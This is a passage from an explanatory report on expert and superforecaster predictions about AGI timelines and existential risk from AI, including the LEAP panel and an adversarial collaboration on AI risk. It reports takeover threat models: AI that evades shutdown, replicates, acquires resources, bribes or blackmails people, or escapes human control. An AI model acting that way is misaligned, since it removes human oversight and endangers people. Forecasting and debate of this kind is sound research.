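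Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun's view that larger language models alone won't reach human-level AI, but the statement covers every current approach. It is also vague about what counts as scaling up. Companies were just beginning to train models to reason at length while the panel was working, and respondents could have disagreed about whether this was a current approach or a new one.

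Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of the people who chose AGI, not of all 475 respondents.

The result is evidence about only one route to AGI. A researcher who expected a new design to produce AGI by 2030 and a philosopher who thought AGI was impossible would both have answered "very unlikely". Either might think AGI would be lethal or harmless. Field's question about existing methods has the same limitation.

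Another question in the AAAI survey suggests that many of the doubters had an alternative in mind. Among respondents who gave an estimate, 61.8% said human-level reasoning would require AI that is at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data. But the people who answered this question may not be the same ones who answered the question on AGI.

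### How many experts answer "never"

Many surveys can't distinguish experts who think human-level AI will come later from those who think it will never be built. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. 49% thought it unlikely, 45% thought it likely and 6% didn't know. The 49% could include people who expect AGI in 2045 and people who think it will never be built. It could also include people who expect AGI in 2035 but think experts will still disagree in 2040 about whether it qualifies.

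Two older surveys let respondents answer "never". In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 respondents when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The share answering "never" was 1.2% for the 10% chance, 4.1% for the 50% chance and 16.5% for the 90% chance. Only the 1.2% came close to calling such a machine impossible, since someone who answered "never" for the 90% chance might still have thought it 80% likely to exist one day.

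In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 25% answered "never" and 67.5% answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni added these together and reported that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. That total combines a view about feasibility with a more common view about timing.

The gap between 1.2% and 25% arises partly because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is far more demanding than the competence at most jobs that Müller and Bostrom asked about. Müller and Bostrom also let people express degrees of doubt, while Etzioni made them choose one answer. Both surveys are too old to show what experts believe now. More recent forecasts suggest that few people in the debate about danger base their case on human-level AI being impossible. Superforecasters thought Carlsmith's timelines premise was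 likely to be true, and the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration gave nearly the same probability of powerful AI by 2100.

### What the results of 2026 changed

According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, the AAAI panel said in 2025 that current AI systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, couldn't learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of past episodes, and had little grasp of physical reality.

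Recent results have weakened the objections about reasoning more than the others. In May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 3% on the abstract puzzles that Chollet and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ARC-AGI-2*. The company's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. When the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By November Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

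In mathematics, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a run of AI results. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, so a knack for finding exceptions doesn't explain the success. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and the proof language Lean verified the main result. The panel had complained that language models reason plausibly but without guarantees, and a Lean proof supplies the guarantee. (Lean is itself a symbolic system, so respondents who expected symbolic methods to matter could count this partly in their favour.)

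AI's progress in software has weakened the objection about planning. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) describes hobbyists using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. AI can check this work against the original game. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks it can check and on open-ended ones, so the objection may still hold for plans whose success is hard to measure.

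None of these results tests whether AI can keep learning for months on the job, remember its own past as a person does, or cope with the physical world. They don't test the conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues either, since proving theorems doesn't require human-like behaviour. They also don't settle whether scaling alone is enough, because the companies have changed their methods as well as the size of their models. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) provides one piece of evidence for scale. It reports that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model on an internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment.

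Assessing doubts about practicality requires evidence from use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

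## When experts expect it, and whether earlier dates go with more worry

Few experts in the debate call AGI impossible, and much of their disagreement about its arrival is over the date. The fullest recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and said in its first report that it planned to continue for another three years. At the time of that report, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the US population.

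### Wave 8 and its definition of AGI

The institute calls each survey a wave. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
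- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A system that could do all this work at ten times the cost of a person would not count, so the definition covers practicality as well as ability.

Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

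The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. An expert who gives that an 80% chance, and a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier if it happens, is giving AGI by 2050 a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if we treat the median answers as one person's and draw a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The remaining 20% could cover AGI after 2100, no AGI ever, or a panel that never agrees.

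With this wording, respondents also have to predict what others will think, as they did for Elon University's question about a scientific consensus. In 2025, the institute had used a similar question about the speed of progress. It changed its report after critics noticed that it had presented a predicted share of the panel as an ordinary probability.

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, but it is not a good measure of how much experts differ. Other LEAP questions show that they differ a lot. In 2025 the institute asked for the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of several famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The top quarter of experts said at least 81%, and the bottom quarter said about 30%. Profession explains little of this disagreement. When the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists,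 industry staff and policy experts in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Expectations of AI's impact have risen since 2025. In Waves 1 and 8, panellists forecast AI's importance in 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The AGI question was new in Wave 8, so there are no earlier answers to tell us whether the expected dates moved too.

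Panellists also considered what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't list their answers. Wave 10, which ran in June and July, covered health, wealth and happiness, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives no new dates for AGI.

### How the panel's shorter forecasts have done

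LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in late 2025 for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

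Something similar happened during Wave 8. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem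 such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

This record is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though we can't tell from it by how much. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, but AGI as defined in Wave 8 has to beat strong professionals in every desk job, including those where nobody can check the work quickly. The survey also closed four months before OpenAI's announcement, so we don't know what the same experts would say now.

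### The forecasts of November 2026

Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated 13 November, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

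Patel changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics, where it has solved many well-defined problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He accepts this limitation but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that make training measurably more efficient. AI could find these by trying an enormous number of ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields. He expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI soon becomes expert in everything else.

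Patel also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. That supports the first part of the argument, but doubling the rate of progress is much less than fitting many years of it into one, and the finding covers only well-scoped tasks.

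Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the second part. Patel (2026) asked him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about a "software-only singularity" in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November. In this scenario, AI improves AI research while the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and the process continues for many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

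Erdil's dates may have moved as well. A 2025 podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. A title is only a rough guide to his view, but full automation is, if anything, a harder milestone than AGI.

Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from his organisation, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

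### Different milestones, different dates

These forecasts span most of a century, partly because they are for different events. The events in the table range from AI passing a test, to matching people at cognitive work, to replacing them across the economy.

| What has to happen | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | LEAP superforecasters | 2028 |
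| The same | LEAP experts | 2030 |
| AI fully automates AI research | Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| AI equals the best human experts in every field | Patel | By 2030 |
| AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work, at a limited cost | LEAP superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | LEAP experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2047 |
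| Full automation | Erdil | 2040 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2116 |

The choice of milestone affects group medians far more than the choice of group does. LEAP's experts put 20 years between the software test and AGI, and its superforecasters put 19. The AI researchers' medians for their two milestones are 69 years apart. Experts and superforecasters who answered the same LEAP question differed by only two or three years.

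This is less true of individuals. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, reports that individuals disagreed a lot and that the two milestones got very different answers. Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same event over the same three years, yet one gave it at least two and a half times the probability that the other did. Definitions also can't explain why Erdil expects full automation ten years before LEAP's median expert expects AGI, even though AGI requires less. A proper variance decomposition would need each person's dates for several milestones, to compare the spread within each person's answers with the spread between people.

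Some forecasters distinguish between milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, extrapolates the rate at which AI speeds up programming to estimate when coding will be automated, a much narrower achievement than superintelligence. Patel gives early dates but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that such models still lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive.

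### Evidence on dates and worry

Patel opened the November conversation by calling timelines "a big crux" between Kokotajlo, whom he described as thinking AI likely to kill everyone within a few years, and Erdil, who doesn't think so. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. In his summary, Patel also named another crux, how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat people. So although Kokotajlo has both the earlier dates and the greater worry, he and Erdil disagree about danger as well as timing.

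The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also combines early dates with serious worry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown, and a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can.

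The views of a few well-known people don't show how common the combination is. A direct test would be to ask each person in a large group for an expected date and a probability of catastrophe, then report the correlation between the two. The studies below come close to this in different ways, but none reports that correlation.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters as having "short-ish timelines" and seeing a high risk of catastrophe. This describes the group's averages, and it would be true even if the members with the earliest dates were the least worried. Most of the forecasters also came through the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously.

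*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much recruitment can matter. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The two groups differed in other ways, and the questions weren't identical, but a study that recruited half its sample from each could find a strong correlation that was absent within either.

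Field reports that agreement with "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" was highly correlated with other beliefs among his 111 experts. Since that statement mixes timing with worry, some correlation with beliefs about risk is almost guaranteed. His averages for each profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), are more informative:

| | AGI is too far away to worry about | Catastrophic risks are overstated |
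|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 1.86 | 1.57 |
| Academics | 3.18 | 3.27 |
| Industry | 2.93 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were much less inclined to agree with either statement, as one would expect if early dates go with worry. But they made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, and most came from a single fellowship programme in AI safety. The comparison between academics and industry staff does not fit this pattern, because people in industry were slightly less likely to call AGI too distant but slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. Field's "timelines" record when people want AGI, not when they expect it. His respondents who wanted it soon tended to see AI as a controllable tool, so a reader who mistook these preferences for forecasts would conclude that early dates go with less worry.

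Earlier dates go with more worry in some comparisons but not in others. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median date for one far-reaching milestone was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although the organisers had chosen the groups for their views on risk. In Wave 8, the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts but were more optimistic, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts. However, the overall effect on one country is different from the chance of catastrophe. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the software engineer was far more confident than David Wallace that the AI would be possible by 2070, but thought it much less dangerous.

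Early dates and serious worry seem to go together among people close to AI safety. Whether they do among AI researchers in general is unknown, and so is the size of any link.

### Why a correlation could mislead

If a good survey found that people who expect advanced AI sooner also give higher probabilities of catastrophe, their dates might be the cause, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's Wave 9 panellists gave this reason for expecting more risk if progress is rapid.

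Worry might also affect the dates people expect. Someone who is afraid of AI may follow news of new models more closely and come to expect faster progress. Worry could instead lead to later dates if people who expect serious accidents also expect governments to respond by slowing development.

Or a third belief could produce both answers, and belief in a software-only singularity is a good candidate. If AI can rapidly improve itself on existing chips, superintelligence will arrive early and suddenly, with little chance to notice and correct problems. Kokotajlo would then have early dates and high worry for the same reason, and persuading him that chip production would be slow might not change his dates or his worry.

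Asking the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, would show whether those who moved their dates earlier also became more worried. This would rule out some explanations, such as lasting differences in temperament. It still wouldn't show whether one change caused the other, because one piece of news, such as an AI escaping from a test environment, could change both answers.

A fixed deadline creates a further problem, which is purely arithmetical. Imagine four equally large groups whose views on danger have nothing to do with their dates:

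| | AI arrives by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100, if it arrives | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and calm | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Early and worried | 90% | 35% | 31.5% |
| Late and calm | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Late and worried | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |

The two early groups give catastrophe an average probability of 18%, and the two late groups give it 6%. Across everyone, the correlation between the first column and the last is about 0.51, although the correlation between the first two columns is zero. It arises because the total already contains the arrival probability. When arrival and danger are independent,

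covariance(arrival, total) = average danger × variance(arrival)

The correlation is positive whenever people disagree about arrival and see any danger, but a later deadline shrinks it. If the early groups gave AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2300 and the late groups gave it 85%, with the same danger figures, the correlation would fall to about 0.07.

Asking only about danger after arrival doesn't fully solve the problem if the deadline stays at 2100. Suppose two people agree on how dangerous advanced AI is, both putting the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% for each year after it arrives, but one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2080. By 2100 the first has counted 70 years of risk, or about 30% in total, and the second has counted 20 years, or about 10%.

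The 2023 survey of AI researchers offers a way round this problem, since one of its questions about extinction had no deadline. Researchers could compare each person's answer to it with when that person expected human-level AI. They would have to estimate that date from the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave for the milestone. Fitting a full curve to these pairs takes judgment about which kind of distribution to use, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Ranking respondents by the year in which their probability reached 50% would avoid some of those choices.

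## A two-month debate between worried experts and sceptical forecasters

People answering a survey can't respond to one another, so a gap between two groups may only mean that neither has heard the other's arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants could respond to one another. From June to October, according to Rose Hadshar, who helped to write up the results, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

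Some readers blamed the study's format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and doubted that they could absorb those arguments in a few months of discussion while also answering many other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test that explanation.

### Eleven people on each side

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed in December 2025.

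The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant worked for 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's positions before looking for possible cruxes.

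The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI holds all the power but billions of people live on would not count.

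| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even at the end, the groups did not overlap. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave a reason from outside the debate, which was that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (One more raised a figure only to correct a typing error.)

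Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the lack of movement in participants' views. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people can repeat an argument without fully taking it in, but these participants had spent far longer on the subject than most people who argue about it.

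### Feasibility explains almost none of the gap

Both groups expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, to exist by 2100. The median probability was 88% among the worried participants and 90% among the sceptics. The groups therefore hardly disagreed about whether such AI was feasible or would arrive this century.

With the product formula, we can divide each group's final median by its figure for powerful AI to get a rough danger figure:

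Worried group: 20% ÷ 88% ≈ 23%

Sceptical group: 0.12% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.13%

The worried group's total is about 167 times the sceptics', and its danger figure is about 170 times theirs, so on this calculation the whole disagreement is about danger.

Dividing medians gives only an approximate answer, because the person with the median total may not be the person with the median arrival figure. Suppose three people give arrival probabilities of 20%, 90% and 100%, and totals of 10%, 9% and 40%. Dividing each person's total by their arrival probability gives danger figures of 50%, 10% and 40%, so the median is 40%. Dividing the median total by the median arrival probability gives 11%, which is too low by a factor of nearly four. An error of that size would be small next to a factor of 170. The calculation also assumes that weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe.

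### Why the rest is not all danger

A more serious problem is that "powerful AI" may not be the AI the worried group fears. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

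A sceptic might expect powerful AI this century but give a low chance of catastrophe by 2100 because they think AI strong enough to cause one will come much later. That is largely a view about timing. One sceptic, James (all participants' names are aliases), said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

How much of the gap is due to timing depends on the chance that each group gives to displacement by 2100, and a median date doesn't reveal that. A date of 2450 suggests only that the median sceptic's chance is below 50%. Suppose that the worried group's chance is 85% and that the catastrophe can't happen without displacement. With the logarithmic split, the conclusion then depends heavily on the figure we assume for the sceptics:

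| Sceptics' chance of displacement by 2100 (invented) | Sceptics' danger, given displacement | Share of the gap due to timing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 55% |
| 1% | 12% | 87% |

Displacement isn't a pure measure of timing either. AI might be able to take control long before it does so, and someone who trusts people to keep such AI in check would give a late date because of their views on danger. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a joint decision or some other reason. The median worried participant gave a 4% chance. It is also unclear whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow its advice.

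The study's conditional forecasts provide a better test. Participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 assuming that a particular milestone had been reached. If the sceptics were calm only because they expected slow progress, assuming an early milestone should have alarmed them.

| Milestone | Chance of it (worried / sceptical) | Catastrophe by 2100, if it happens (worried / sceptical) |
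|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it, without being asked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% |
| By 2030, METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| By 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% |

Before any of these assumptions, the sceptics' median was about 0.1%, so each milestone would raise it by a factor of two to ten. Faster progress would worry them more, but they would still be far less worried than the other group. This is good evidence that the two groups disagree about danger. It isn't conclusive, because a sceptic could accept any of these milestones and still expect AI to need another century or two to overpower humanity.

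Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same sign of rapid progress in the growth question. Ten of the 22 thought that growth above 15% would mean a higher risk, eight thought a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some of those who expected a lower risk reasoned that such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable AI.

### Wider harms over a thousand years

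The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

| When the harm happens | Worried group | Sceptical group |
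|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' medians add up to about 110%, which one person's probabilities could not do. Adding their figures for the three periods gives a total risk of 40%, and subtracting their "never" figure from 100% gives 30%.)

The worried group places about nine-tenths of the harm before 2100, while the sceptics place about a fifth there. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's median was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times the sceptics' by the same date and 1.3 times over the whole thousand years. Most of the narrowing in the ratio therefore comes from including more harms rather than from extending the period.

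In percentage points, by contrast, the gap grows from 20 to 27 when the wider harms are included, then falls to 10 over the longer period. Anyone who says that the two groups "mostly agree in the long run" should specify which harms and which measure they mean.

The groups disagreed most about AI causing human extinction without any person intending it. The median forecasts for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were 12% in the worried group and 0.02% among the sceptics. For AI causing it unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. The groups were closer on people using AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the worried group about human misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being, giving it a 4% chance compared with 2%.

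The gap remains wide when the question includes disasters that some people survive. The worried group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

### The sceptics' reasons

Some of the sceptics' reasons concerned timing. They expected a long tail of important tasks to still require people even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, much as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations. They also thought that AI would need physical skill to gain power over resources, and that robotics would advance more slowly than reasoning. In follow-up interviews, two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data the way people do, because they expected limited gains from reading text.

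On danger, the sceptics saw no strong reason to expect an AI to have a goal that required killing everyone. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few fellow sceptics would call that high. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every one on Earth. Several sceptics added that violence uses up resources and is risky for whoever uses it, that AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values, and that people would react strongly to early signs of trouble.

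The worried group replied that an AI with almost any goal could use the resources people depend on, and might see people as a threat to its control of those resources. It wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people. A system can also copy human behaviour in training without acquiring the values behind it, so it may behave quite differently in a new situation.

The two groups' arguments reflected a disagreement about how to forecast. Many sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities. Teshi, from the worried group, observed that worried people tend to list what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares and Carlsmith argued over the same choice between lists. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died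 out after humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted long, untested theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Several sceptics nevertheless thought the risk was too high. Gus called even 1% a high risk. Another sceptic argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same policy response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Those figures are close to the two groups' medians for that event. Anyone who accepts this argument can support strong precautions without settling who is right about the probability. But it is one participant's opinion, and it is harder to apply to existential catastrophe, which the median sceptic put at only about an eighth of 1%.

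### What one answer could settle

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each question in two ways.

Value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast:

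value of information = P(yes) × change if yes + P(no) × change if no

The calculation measures each change with a logarithmic score for accuracy. A question can be important in general and still have no value of information for a particular person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the study, includes the example of Eve, a sceptic who gave a 3% chance of catastrophe. Eve gave a 15% chance that two things would both happen: AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030, and a cyber breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. The question had no value of information for Eve because Eve's forecast would still be 3% if both happened.

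For the median worried participant, the best real question was 5.3% as informative as one that would reveal for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For the median sceptic, the figure was 9.5%. A worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% would get about 5.3% from a question with a 20% chance of a yes, if a yes would lower their forecast to 6% and a no would raise it to 30%.

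Among the questions due by 2030, each group's most informative one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved, which would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate at all.

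Value of discrimination measures how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question on this measure was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake and Yael, a pair near the middle of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant.

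| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, and a no would bring them closer together. To weigh these possibilities we need a single probability of a yes. Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315 ÷ 0.685 = 0.460. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

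22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%, and they express this as 1.2 points.

The reduction is small partly because Yael's current forecast already takes both possible answers into account. Yael would forecast 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no, which average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes. If Blake had also given a 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap in percentage points would be almost exactly the same as the current one. The expected convergence for this pair therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely a yes is, and their estimates differ only by a factor of two. Blake's forecast would also hardly change after either answer.

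Rosenberg and colleagues invented another pair, Alice and Bob, to show what a much better crux would look like. Alice gives a 1% chance of extinction and Bob gives 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice puts the chance of that growth at 1% and Bob puts it at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened and will agree almost completely. A dispute that was really about how fast AI will advance in the next few years would look like theirs, but none of the questions in the study came close to resolving the typical pair's disagreement this way.

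Some pairs would converge more. The answer to the METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, from the worried group. The question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. Several answers together might reduce disagreement more than any single answer, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event. And 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100, so perhaps no question with that deadline could reduce disagreement much more.

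### How far to trust the numbers

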